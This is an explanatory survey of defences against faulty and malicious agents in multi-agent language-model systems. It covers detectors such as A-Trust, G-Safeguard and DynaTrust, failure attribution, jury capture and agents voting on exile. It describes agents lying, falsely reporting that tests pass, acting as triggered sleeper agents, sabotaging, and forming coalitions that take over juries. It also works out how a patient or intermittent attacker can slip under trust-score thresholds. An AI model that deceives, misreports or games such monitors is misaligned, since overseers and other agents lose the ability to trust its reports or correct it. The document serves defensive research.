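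Persuasive liars are a problem even when the agent can judge the answer. The risk grows with the number of liars, as it does with repeated exposure to a false claim. If each of six liars independently has a 5% chance of persuading the agent, there is a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. Liars that adapt to the agent's replies can try again in the next round. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that W-MSR, CP-WBFT and SAC gave only partial protection against a single persuasive insider in a debate.

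*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a voting rule can't withstand both a faulty minority and a slight faulty majority if it uses only final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. For example, if three of seven agents are faulty and vote for the wrong one of two possible answers, the right answer gets four votes, so the rule must choose the answer with four votes to be correct. If four agents are faulty, the wrong answer gets four votes and the same rule has to choose it.

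To do better, the rule needs more information, such as the agents' reasoning or their past records. In the paper's method, agents take turns adding to one shared solution, so an agent in the minority can correct a mistake before the group answers. This works only if the corrections have more influence than the errors other agents add.

Even when the number of Byzantine agents is within the classical limit, agents can agree on a wrong answer. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore proposes a separate limit on the number of agents that follow the protocol but endorse the same false claim.

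### What the extra calls buy

Messages between computers cost very little, but each call to a language model costs money and can take seconds or minutes. The number of calls is therefore the main cost of these methods. For SAC, Lee and colleagues give the number of calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds as

*n*(1 + 2*T*),

because each agent makes one call to answer the question, then one to score and one to revise in every round. The other figures in this table follow from the steps of each method, for seven agents that can all hear one another:

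| Method | Model calls | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote, counted by a program | 7 | 0 |
| CP-WBFT with stated confidence | 7 | 42 |
| DecentLLMs with 7 workers and 7 evaluators | 14 | 91 |
| SAC with 6 rounds | 91 | 252 |

In practice, DecentLLMs would need more messages to stop faulty agents from sending different scores to different evaluators. Unstructured discussion can take far more calls than any of these. In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, each agent makes two calls per round, so eight agents that fail to agree on a number within 50 rounds make 800 calls.

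Experiments with honest agents suggest that extra discussion seldom improves accuracy much. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested three-round debates between three agents, using 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of the four tests. But a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model did about as well as debate on most tests, and 2.3 points better on common-sense questions.

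Other comparisons had similar results. *PACE* (2026) compares debate among five agents with a simple vote on their first answers, across 14 combinations of model and test. Debate did better in six, worse in seven and the same in one. In a separate comparison using similar amounts of computing, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers from one model. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate among copies of a small model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as having each copy correct its own work, with similar or lower accuracy.

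Debate may help more when the agents run on different models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams corrected 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for single-model teams. Most corrections came in the first exchange, so a coordinator could stop there and save most of the computation.

None of these debate experiments included a lying agent, so they can't show what a filter such as SAC saves when one is present. A coordinator often has a defence that takes less compute. In the release example, it can rerun the 400 tests without calling a model. Methods like SAC make more sense when no program can check the answer but a capable agent can, as with a security review, and when the agents belong to different owners who won't accept one coordinator's decision.

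## Experiments in finding the faulty agent and cutting it off

A voting rule can stop a faulty agent from deciding the result, but the agent is still there for the next vote. To remove it, a coordinator has to notice that something is wrong, identify the agent responsible and cut it off. A coordinator can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In the release example, customers' complaints about failed payments show that something went wrong, but not which of the seven agents caused it.

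*CatchBench* (2026) separates raising an alarm while agents are still working from assigning blame after a failure. Assigning blame should be easier, because the record is complete and the failure is known to have happened, but it comes too late to prevent the damage.

### Naming the agent after a failure

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 records of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each record with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The work took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The resulting dataset, Who&When, has become the standard test for identifying a faulty agent.

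The experts looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose a coding agent wrote a bug that makes three tests fail, and the test agent then reported that all tests passed. Correcting either mistake would have led to a working release, but the coding agent made its mistake first, so it gets all the blame. A coordinator deciding whose reports to believe would care more about the test agent.

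Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the decisive error. When the model read the whole record at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, against about 21% for random guessing. It found the exact step more often when it read the record one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. On the longest records, which ran to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

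The answers were more useful when combined across many failures. In Magentic-One, one of the systems, the web-browsing agent caused more failures than any other agent, and every method identified it as the most frequent cause. A coordinator could therefore use such a method to decide which agent to investigate, even if it can't rely on the answer in a single case.

### Following an error through the record

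Newer methods do better by working out which steps used the results of earlier ones. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a system that had to count the films common to two top-ten lists. The browsing agent fetched the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent misread it, leaving out the film in tenth place and including the one below. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. DeFA links these steps, compares what each agent received with what it did, and correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

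With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When records and the right step in 52.7%. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. Combining its results for the two parts of the dataset gives 69.0% for the agent and 44.6% for the step. Liao, Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o, as Zhang and colleagues had, so most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from the methods rather than from stronger models.

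DeFA's advantage shrinks if a rough location is enough. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the decisive error 71.7% of the time, while giving the same model the whole record did so 68.5% of the time. If a person is going to read that part of the record anyway, this simpler method may be good enough.

DeFA scored even higher on a sample from Who&When Pro, a larger dataset in which researchers planted the errors. It found the right agent 85.4% of the time and the right step 80.3% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well it diagnoses natural failures, because the simple whole-record method, using the same model, found the right step 69.7% of the time on this sample but only 17.9% on Who&When. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in Who&When Pro that can help a method guess the answer without analyzing the failure.

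### Failures with no single culprit

All these scores assume that one agent is responsible for each failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 records in detail and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results.

Many of these failures involve more than one party. A design fault may lie with the person who set up the system rather than with any agent. In one type of coordination failure, an agent ignores what another agent tells it, but the message may have been unclear. A checking failure requires one agent to make a mistake and another to miss it. In many of the records, Zhang and colleagues' experts found that several agents had made mistakes, and they had to choose the most serious mistake.

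Deciding whether an agent is faulty gets harder when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the same act can serve one person loyally and fail another. For example, an agent that keeps its owner's calendar private may prevent a group from finding a meeting time.

A coordinator can partly avoid this problem by recording what each agent did with the error instead of looking for one agent to blame. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines each point where one agent uses another's output and asks whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. On four sets of records, adding these findings raised the share of correctly identified steps by 2.4–3.4 percentage points, while information about which steps were connected, used by itself, gave mixed results. An agent that accurately repeats a false report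 may need better instructions about checking, but it doesn't deserve the same penalty as the agent that made the report up.

### Reading trust from a model's attention

To stop a faulty agent before the job fails, a coordinator needs a detector that runs while the agents work. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such detector, A-Trust, which scores each message for six faults: being false, self-contradictory, off-topic, biased, unclear or badly written. The list draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation.

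A-Trust doesn't ask a model for its opinion of the message. It measures how the model processes the text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight that controls how much it influences what comes next. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, untrustworthy messages tended to receive more attention than normal ones, and different faults activated different heads. A-Trust uses this pattern as follows:

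1. It gives the model the task, the earlier messages and the new message.
2. For each head in each of the model's 32 layers, it takes the weights *α* that the last token gives to the *m* tokens of the message, and calculates their geometric mean, (*α*₁ × *α*₂ × … × *α*ₘ)^(1/*m*).
3. It averages the results over the layers, which leaves one number for each of the 32 head positions.
4. Six small classifiers turn these numbers into six probabilities, one for each fault.

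The researchers trained the classifiers on messages that each had exactly one of the faults, along with others that had none.

A trust management system then blocks a message if any of the six probabilities is above a set threshold. If the score for factual accuracy is borderline, it queries another model with access to Google Search. It also adds the time, the scores and any violations to the sender's record. If more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries were violations, the system removes the agent.

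In tests with four kinds of attack and teams of four to six agents, A-Trust flagged 77–90% of malicious messages, while a model asked to rate the messages caught only 50–68%. A-Trust also flagged 7–10% of messages in runs where nobody attacked and the team answered correctly. The removal rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones.

The defence recovered much but not all of the lost performance. A chain of agents answering physics questions got 41.7% wrong without an attack and 69.3% wrong under AutoTransform, an attack from Huang and colleagues that makes an agent add subtle errors. Blocking messages reduced the error rate to 51.4%, and removing the agent reduced it to 49.6%. Without an attack, the filter increased the error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the team's structure.

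The perfect removal result depends on attackers misbehaving almost all the time. Suppose an agent lies in half its messages, and A-Trust flags 85% of the lies and 8% of the honest messages. The agent's violation rate would be about 47%, so the system would never remove it.

A-Trust would probably also miss the test agent's false report. "All 400 tests pass" is clear, relevant and well written, and a Google search can't show what happened in a private test run.

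### Cutting links in the graph of messages

A-Trust scores messages one at a time, whereas G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes who sent what to whom. After each round of discussion, it represents the team as a graph, with agents as points and their messages as links, and converts the text of the messages into numbers that represent its meaning. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages, and outputs the probability that each agent is compromised.

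G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents before the next round. These agents still receive messages from the others, so the quarantine is only partial. It limits the spread of false claims but wouldn't stop an agent from collecting private data.

The researchers trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents, some of them told to mislead the others, then tested it on teams that used other models. The effect was sometimes large. In a star-shaped team running DeepSeek-V3, 25% of agents gave wrong answers to common-sense questions at the start. After three rounds with attackers present, the figure was 74% without the defence and 29% with it. The detector also worked on larger teams without retraining, reducing the share of agents giving wrong answers from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

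The defence did not always help. When the attack came through the agents' tools and the agents used Claude 3.5 Haiku, it succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four network shapes tested. In the star network, the attack's success rate was 17% without the defence and 25% with it.

In a test with agents playing different roles, G-Safeguard recognised attackers with more than 80% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how many honest agents G-Safeguard cut off by mistake, which a coordinator would need to know before letting it isolate agents automatically.

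### Agents that behave well at first

A sleeper agent behaves normally until a particular trigger turns it malicious. In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a defence that records each agent's behaviour and becomes less tolerant as violations add up.

A small model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another and lets clearly harmless ones through. Other agents with relevant skills and good records act as jurors for the rest. Each juror votes to allow or block the instruction, and its vote counts in proportion to its trust score times its stated confidence. A dishonest juror could exaggerate its confidence, as in other systems that use stated confidence.

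The verdict then changes the sender's trust score, a version of the beta score in which *α* counts safe actions and *β* unsafe ones:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

A safe action adds 1 to *α*, but an unsafe one adds a much larger penalty to *β*. Both amounts can be higher for critical tasks. Suppose the penalty is 10 and an agent has *α* = 20 and *β* = 1, so its trust is 0.95. One unsafe action lowers it to 20/31, or 0.65, and it would take 189 safe actions to get back to 0.95.

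If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts it off and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory. In the example, this takes five unsafe actions. But an agent that had first built up 200 safe actions could commit 46 unsafe ones and be removed only after the 47th. The jury can still block each of those actions, but the trust score alone is slow to remove a patient attacker. A forgetting factor, which gives older actions less weight, would help.

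The experiments mixed five ordinary programming tasks with every malicious trigger, and used four agent frameworks and five models. The researchers compared DynaTrust with a zero-trust policy that isolates an agent after a single failed check:

| Defence | Malicious actions blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Zero trust | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
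| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

The zero-trust policy blocked slightly more attacks but reduced task completion by almost 19 percentage points. This is good evidence for waiting before isolating an agent, as long as something else blocks its harmful actions in the meantime.

In a 100-turn example, a sleeper agent attacked as early as turn 7, but its score didn't fall below 0.3 until turn 69. A replacement then took over its work. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy is a good remedy if the problem is in the agent's memory, but the copy will have the same problem if the cause is the model or the role's instructions.

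### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many agents are faulty. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, 10 of them faulty, and its detector catches 95% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It will flag, on average,

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 faulty agents, and

990 × 0.02 = 19.8 honest agents.

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 flagged agents, or about 32%, are faulty. A coordinator that removed every flagged agent would remove about two honest agents for each faulty one.

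Suppose the coordinator acts only when two detectors with these error rates both flag an agent. If the detectors' errors are independent, both will flag about 10 × 0.95² = 9.0 faulty agents and 990 × 0.02² = 0.4 honest ones. On average, the coordinator misses about 0.5 more faulty agents than with one detector but avoids nearly all the false alarms.

The errors may well not be independent. Two detectors that use similar models may both react to an honest agent's unusual writing style. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the formula for shared errors gives the chance that both flag the same honest agent as

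0.02² + *ρ* × 0.02 × 0.98.

With *ρ* = 0.25, this is 0.0053, or about 5.2 honest agents out of 990. That is 13 times as many as with independent detectors. The same formula applies to the faulty agents:

| Rule for acting | Faulty agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
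| Two alarms, correlation of 0.25 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 64% |
| Two alarms, identical errors | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |

A second check adds no information if it always makes the same errors as the first, so it should use different evidence. For example, if the first check flagged a report because of its wording, the second could rerun the tests.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they copy one another. In *POIROT* (2026), a system's own agents vote on which part caused a failure. In one setting, with a DeepSeek model on one set of tasks, the agents followed one another, and 55% of the verdicts were unanimous. In another setting, only 1% were unanimous, and accuracy was 30 percentage points higher.

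In the published experiments, the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common malicious tasks are. About one task in six was malicious in the DynaTrust experiments, so roughly 89% of alarms would have been correct. If only one in 100 had been malicious, about 30% of alarms would have been correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

A-Trust has a related weakness in how it sets its thresholds. It adds the share of faulty messages it flags to the share of good ones it accepts, then subtracts the two error rates, and picks the threshold that gives the highest total. This works out to maximising

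2 × (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

which treats a percentage point on either rate as equally important. But with 10 faulty agents in 1,000, one point on the detection rate is worth 0.1 of a faulty agent, while one point on the false-alarm rate costs 9.9 honest ones.

False alarms also accumulate over time. If a detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging an honest agent at each check, and the checks are independent, the agent has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks. Removing agents after a single alarm would eventually remove most of the honest ones.

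### Matching the response to the evidence

A coordinator doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and removing the agent. It can start with measures that do little harm if the alarm is false:

| Response | What the coordinator does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Counts the agent's opinion for less | Weak evidence, such as a slowly falling score |
| Second check | Tests the agent's work using different evidence | One alarm |
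| Reduced permissions | Lets the agent suggest actions but not carry them out | One alarm, if the agent's actions are hard to undo |
| Quarantine | Cuts off messages, permissions and shared data | Two alarms from different evidence, or one if the possible damage is large |
| Removal | Gives the role to another agent permanently | A confirmed fault that nobody can fix |

The trust-adjusting defence of Abedini and colleagues lowers an agent's weight. This only makes sense where agents give opinions, since a deployment agent with half its usual weight can still deploy a broken program. The coordinator decides on sanctions here, whereas in simulated communities the agents vote on them.

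The right moment for quarantine depends on the cost of a mistake. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is faulty, *D* the damage that quarantine would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of losing the agent for a while if it is honest. Quarantine is worthwhile when

*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

Suppose one alarm makes it 32% likely that an agent is faulty, as in the example of 1,000 agents, and replacing an honest agent takes 30 minutes. A faulty deployment agent could cause 600 minutes of repairs. Quarantining it would save about 194 minutes on average and lose about 20, so the coordinator should act on the first alarm. A faulty documentation agent could cause only 20 minutes of work. Quarantining it would save about 6 minutes on average and still lose about 20, so the coordinator should do a second check first. If an independent second alarm raises *q*, the probability that the agent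 is faulty, to 96%, the coordinator should quarantine the documentation agent too.

Cancelling a suspect agent's access keys and issuing a new fencing token quarantines the agent even if it doesn't cooperate. If it was doing something urgent, a replacement needs the task and the original evidence, but shouldn't be given the suspect agent's notes.

### Repairing the work that others built on

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard identifies an attacker only after the attacker has influenced other agents, so the coordinator also has to find everything that depended on the faulty output.

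A method such as DeFA finds the cause of a failure by following the links in a graph back from the wrong result. A coordinator can use the same graph to find the damage by following the links forward from the first false claim. It should check each step it reaches, because a later agent may have ignored the claim or already corrected it.

In the release example, the repair could go like this:

1. The coordinator marks the test report as false and tells every agent that received it.
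2. It puts the previous version of the program back on the servers and withdraws the broken package.
3. It reruns the tests, has a coding agent fix the bug, and runs all 400 tests again.
4. The packaging and deployment agents repeat their work with the corrected code.
5. Someone checks the payments that customers made while the broken version was running.

The last step is necessary because restoring the old program doesn't reverse a wrong charge. The documentation can probably stay as it is, since it didn't depend on the test report. The security agent only needs to review the code that changed.

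Correcting the agents' memories is harder. An agent may have summarised the false report in its own notes, where a search for the original wording won't find it. If the coordinator can't tell whether an agent still relies on the claim, it is safer to restart that agent from a state saved before the report arrived and give it the corrected evidence. Like any restarted agent, it also needs a list of the actions it has already taken.

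Diagnosing a failure can also help prevent later ones. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's explanations into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6–15 percentage points higher than when the system analysed the failures itself.

### Letting an honest agent back in

Even a good detector will sometimes cut off an honest agent if it runs enough checks. DynaTrust lets an agent slowly regain trust while it is still working, but once the system cuts an agent off, that agent can't send messages that would improve its score. An agent that is cut off therefore needs another way to show that it works properly.

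The simplest way to check whether an alarm was false is to examine the evidence behind it. If a detector flagged the test agent for claiming that all tests pass, and a clean rerun shows that they do, the coordinator should restore the agent's permissions and delete the penalty from its record. Leaving the penalty there would make the next false alarm more damaging. The coordinator should also record the mistake against the detector, because interpreting future alarms requires an accurate false-alarm rate.

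If the evidence is unclear, the coordinator can give the agent trial tasks with known answers and keep its results out of the real work. A faulty agent with an independent 20% chance of failing each trial would pass 10 in a row 11% of the time and 14 in a row 4% of the time. An agent that passes could return to low-risk work with extra checks and regain its other permissions in stages.

Trial tasks are a poor test for a sleeper agent, so a coordinator that suspects sabotage is safer keeping the old agent out and starting a clean copy, provided the model and instructions aren't the source of the problem. If they are, the coordinator should also check every other agent that uses them, including those that have never set off an alarm.

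## Simulated communities in which agents sanction each other

A coordinator can cut off a faulty agent only if the other agents accept its authority. Agents that belong to different companies may have no such coordinator, so they have to judge and exclude one another. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated communities, where agents can file complaints, sit on juries, write laws and expel members.

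### Juries that judge proofs

Google DeepMind posted *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the paper describes a community of 100 agents, most running on Gemini 4 models, that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, the proof-checking language. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

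Without governance, 44–50% of proofs were fraudulent, and the fraudulent ones accumulated in the agents' shared library. When the agents could review each other's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender. They sanctioned no honest agents in these tests. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

This is much better than the methods that name a faulty agent from the record of a failed job, which are right about 70% of the time. The main reason is probably that an honest juror can check a suspect proof with software instead of trusting anyone's claim. A jury judging whether a security review was careless would have no such software. The 37 conditions also averaged only five or six runs each. A failure that occurs in one run out of ten would be absent from six runs more than half the time.

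The system failed when about half the agents were dishonest and worked together, because they could take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents.

### How a coalition captures a jury

Suppose a community picks seven jurors at random and expels an agent if at least four vote to expel it. If the community is large, the chance of drawing a given number of dishonest jurors can be calculated with the formula for wrong votes among seven agents, using the share of dishonest agents in the community in place of the error rate.

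When a third of the agents are dishonest, a group of seven has about a 17% chance of a dishonest majority (12.8% for four dishonest agents, 3.8% for five, 0.6% for six and 0.05% for seven). When half are dishonest, the chance is 50%.

Even a 17% chance of controlling a jury is dangerous if the coalition can accuse the same agent repeatedly. With a new jury each time, the coalition has a 53% chance of controlling at least one jury in four trials. A community therefore needs a rule against retrying an agent on the same evidence.

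A bigger jury makes a dishonest majority less likely only if the coalition of dishonest agents is a minority. With 21 jurors and a third of the agents dishonest, the chance of a dishonest majority falls to about 6%. If half the agents are dishonest, it stays at 50% for any odd number of jurors.

The community could also require more votes to expel an agent, but this makes it easier for dishonest jurors to protect a guilty member of their coalition. The table shows both risks for a jury of seven:

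| Votes needed to expel | Coalition can expel an honest agent (a third dishonest) | Coalition can save its own member (a third dishonest) | Coalition can expel an honest agent (half dishonest) | Coalition can save its own member (half dishonest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 43% | 23% | 77% |
| 6 | 1% | 74% | 6% | 94% |

A high threshold for expulsion makes sense when wrongly expelling an agent would do a lot of harm and something else, such as a second check, limits the harm a guilty agent can do in the meantime.

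Expulsions also change the balance of later juries. Suppose a coalition of 40 dishonest agents in a community of 100 has a majority on 29% of juries. If it expels 20 honest agents, it makes up half of the remaining 80 and controls half the juries. Juries with an honest majority reduce the coalition's share by expelling its members. When the coalition is well below half the community, the honest side wins more of these trials, but near half, either side can gain an advantage and keep it.

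EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary peer juries. If the jurors come from a group that the coalition hasn't joined, the coalition's share of the wider community no longer matters. But somebody has to choose those jurors, and a coalition that took over a permanent police jury would decide every case. A faulty agent at the hub of a star-shaped team poses a similar danger.

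### Refusing an action or punishing it afterwards

A jury acts only after an agent has done something wrong. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares punishment with software that blocks a harmful action before it takes effect. The researchers rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where an earlier community of agents running on the Grok model had turned violent and died out within four days. Their version has ten agents, who can work, talk and vote but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. They used Grok for every agent to make the test hard.

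In one of their studies, they ran each set of rules five times, for three simulated days at a time. Under the two punishment rules, agents could report a crime at the police station. The system then tried to prove the report, either from witnesses, with a success rate taken from Australian crime statistics, or from a signed log of every action. The table gives the total number of crimes. Anchor is an agent whose profile tells it to create conflict:

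| Rule | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment, proof from witnesses | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment, proof from signed log | 251 | 9 |
| Refusal in advance | 0 | 0 |

Refusal worked because the software rejected all 37 attempts, so the result shows little about the agents. Punishment seems to have discouraged the other nine agents but not Anchor. The runs varied too much to conclude that punishment made Anchor worse. With the signed log, the number of crimes per run ranged from 2 to 123.

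The agents had reported few crimes because they had to walk to the police station, so a follow-up study let them report from anywhere. The system proved 92% of reports when it used the signed log and 42% when it relied on witnesses. Agents committed 118 crimes with the log and 154 with witnesses. The nine agents other than Anchor accounted for nearly half of that difference, with 11 crimes under the log and 28 under witnesses. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

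Part of the problem was that crime still paid. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which raises an agent's pay, and that a proven report cost 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore

0.33 × 210 = 69 points when the log proved every valid report, and

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34 points when witnesses proved 48.6% of them.

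Both are below 80. With the log, intimidation would stop being worthwhile once agents reported more than 38% of cases. With witnesses, the threshold would be 78%. Even that might not have changed Anchor's behaviour, since in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict its profile prescribed.

The experiment can't show whether the log itself discouraged crime, because the researchers told one group that the system would always prove a reported crime and the other group only that it might. That difference in wording could explain the result. In an earlier study, signing every action without enforcement made no meaningful difference.

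If the software refuses one harmful action, an agent may switch to another, so the rules have to cover all harmful actions. In one run, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and when the agents had used up their allowance of intimidation, they switched to punching.

### When the referee cheats

In these studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. For the fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C, and made one of them dishonest. Anchor belonged to C.

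In the central version, C ran the platform, refused forbidden actions and kept the only log. In the shared version, each organisation checked every action itself. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and C took no part in judging complaints against its own agents.

The researchers then programmed C to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and had its agents file false reports against members of A and B. The cheating came from C's software, not from decisions by the agents. Each version ran five times:

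| Who checks actions and reports | Conduct of C | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Honest | 0 | None filed |
| C alone | Cheats | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation | Honest | 0 | None filed |
| Every organisation | Cheats | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host did as well as the shared system, so a company that owns all its agents gains little from the extra checks. When C cheated, the central platform upheld none of the agents' 42 genuine complaints, and all 55 false reports led to sanctions against innocent agents. More than half of the crimes were against C's own agents.

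The results in the table mostly follow from the design. The behaviour of the honest organisations' agents is more informative because the researchers predicted it wrongly. They expected these agents to stop complaining once complaints had no effect, or to retaliate. Instead, the agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and didn't retaliate. No agent proposed removing a member of C, although the rules allowed it. These agents never organised against a corrupt referee, so designers of such systems should not count on agents to do so.

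The shared system also lets every organisation veto the others' actions. A dishonest organisation could veto honest work and halt the town, much as too large a quorum lets faulty agents block a vote. C's scripted cheating didn't include this. Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the protocol behind the shared log, and all three researchers designed the rules that run on it, so they have an interest in its success. They registered their hypotheses before each study and published all the data, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result.

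### Voting to exile a member

The residents of the simulated town lived mostly under rules the researchers had built into it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own binding rules, including rules that expel a member.

Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round and starves if its catch and savings don't cover this. A full lake of 100 can supply 50 fish a round indefinitely, well above the 35 the agents need. In the harshest version, the capacity gradually falls to 56, so the lake can supply only 28 a round, enough for four agents.

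The agents can propose laws as short computer programs. A law might limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the agents its immediate effects. The law passes if a majority of agents vote for it.

When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. The gain may be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, letting agents make laws raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%.

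The agents sometimes proposed expelling members but rarely voted for it. Laws that named an agent to be removed made up 17% of all proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed. In the harshest version of the simulation, 91 of 118 such laws would have removed two or more agents at once, although the lake could have fed four. Only one of those 91 passed, and the agent that proposed it had included itself among the four members to be removed.

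To find out what influenced the votes, Rehm asked eight models to vote on versions of a law from one of the games. When the removal was immediate and the test named the agent, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a future crisis, so the test showed no victim, 55% were.

Both the delay and the missing name could have caused the gap, so Rehm tested them separately:

| What voters saw | Votes in favour |
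|---|---|
| Immediate removal, agent named | 9% |
| Immediate removal, "1 agent" | 15% |
| Future removal, no agent named | 55% |

These figures come from a follow-up test, so they differ slightly from the main result. Hiding the agent's name changed support for an immediate removal only slightly, which suggests that timing mattered more. But naming the agent mattered a good deal when the removal lay in the future. In the main test, support for a future removal fell from 55% to 33% when a note named the agent. Most of that drop came from agents that learned they were voting on their own removal.

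Two-thirds of the reasons the agents gave for their votes on the delayed law mentioned the removal, so they hadn't simply overlooked the clause. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, support fell for both versions, but the delayed one still received more votes (35% against 4%).

A community could use this by agreeing on exclusion rules before anyone knows which agents they will affect. In the release example, the agents might agree that an agent loses its permission to deploy if it ignores a failed test. But a hostile agent could use the same method to pass a rule aimed at one particular agent. The software should therefore run each rule on several possible future situations before a vote and show which agents the rule would remove.

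Short notes added to the ballot also had large effects. Under severe scarcity, 91% of votes favoured the voter's own removal after a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest. A note stating that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive cut it by 10 points. The agents may have been correctly applying the rule in the first of these notes, since the law on the ballot met none of its conditions.

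The agents facing exile had done nothing wrong, so these votes don't show how a group would treat a liar. The study does show that exclusion isn't always the best option. Giving each group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in ten of the 11 successful groups nobody had to leave. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share to only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

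### Sanctions that start small

When nobody has given agents a way to settle a dispute, they may also improvise one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic in which agents had incompatible goals and no agreed authority. Some escalated to sabotage. In one case, the agents held a performance tournament and the losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. The outcomes depended strongly on the generation of Claude.

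An agreed procedure would at least settle, before a dispute begins, who chooses the measures. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes such a procedure for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Penalties start with a warning, then escalate to limits on how often the agent can act, suspension of its privileges and finally a ban. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count more than a bad contribution.

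Johnson's protocol has software enforce the restrictions because many agents wouldn't remember a warning. At the higher levels, it also notifies the agent's operator, who can repair or pause the agent.

The protocol treats broken agents differently from hostile ones. If an agent's errors look random, such as duplicate submissions or erratic votes, the protocol gives its votes less weight and puts its contributions in a low-priority queue. This "quarantine" is milder than a complete cutoff and doesn't count as a violation. If nobody repairs the agent within a set time, the ordinary penalties begin. Errors that depend systematically on the quality of the work, such as regularly approving bad entries, point to hostile intent.

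This distinction is hard to apply to language models. A model that misreads the same kind of log every time makes systematic errors without being hostile, and a hostile agent could add random mistakes to look faulty. The time limit prevents a hostile agent from hiding in quarantine forever, but an honest agent that keeps making the same mistake could still be banned.

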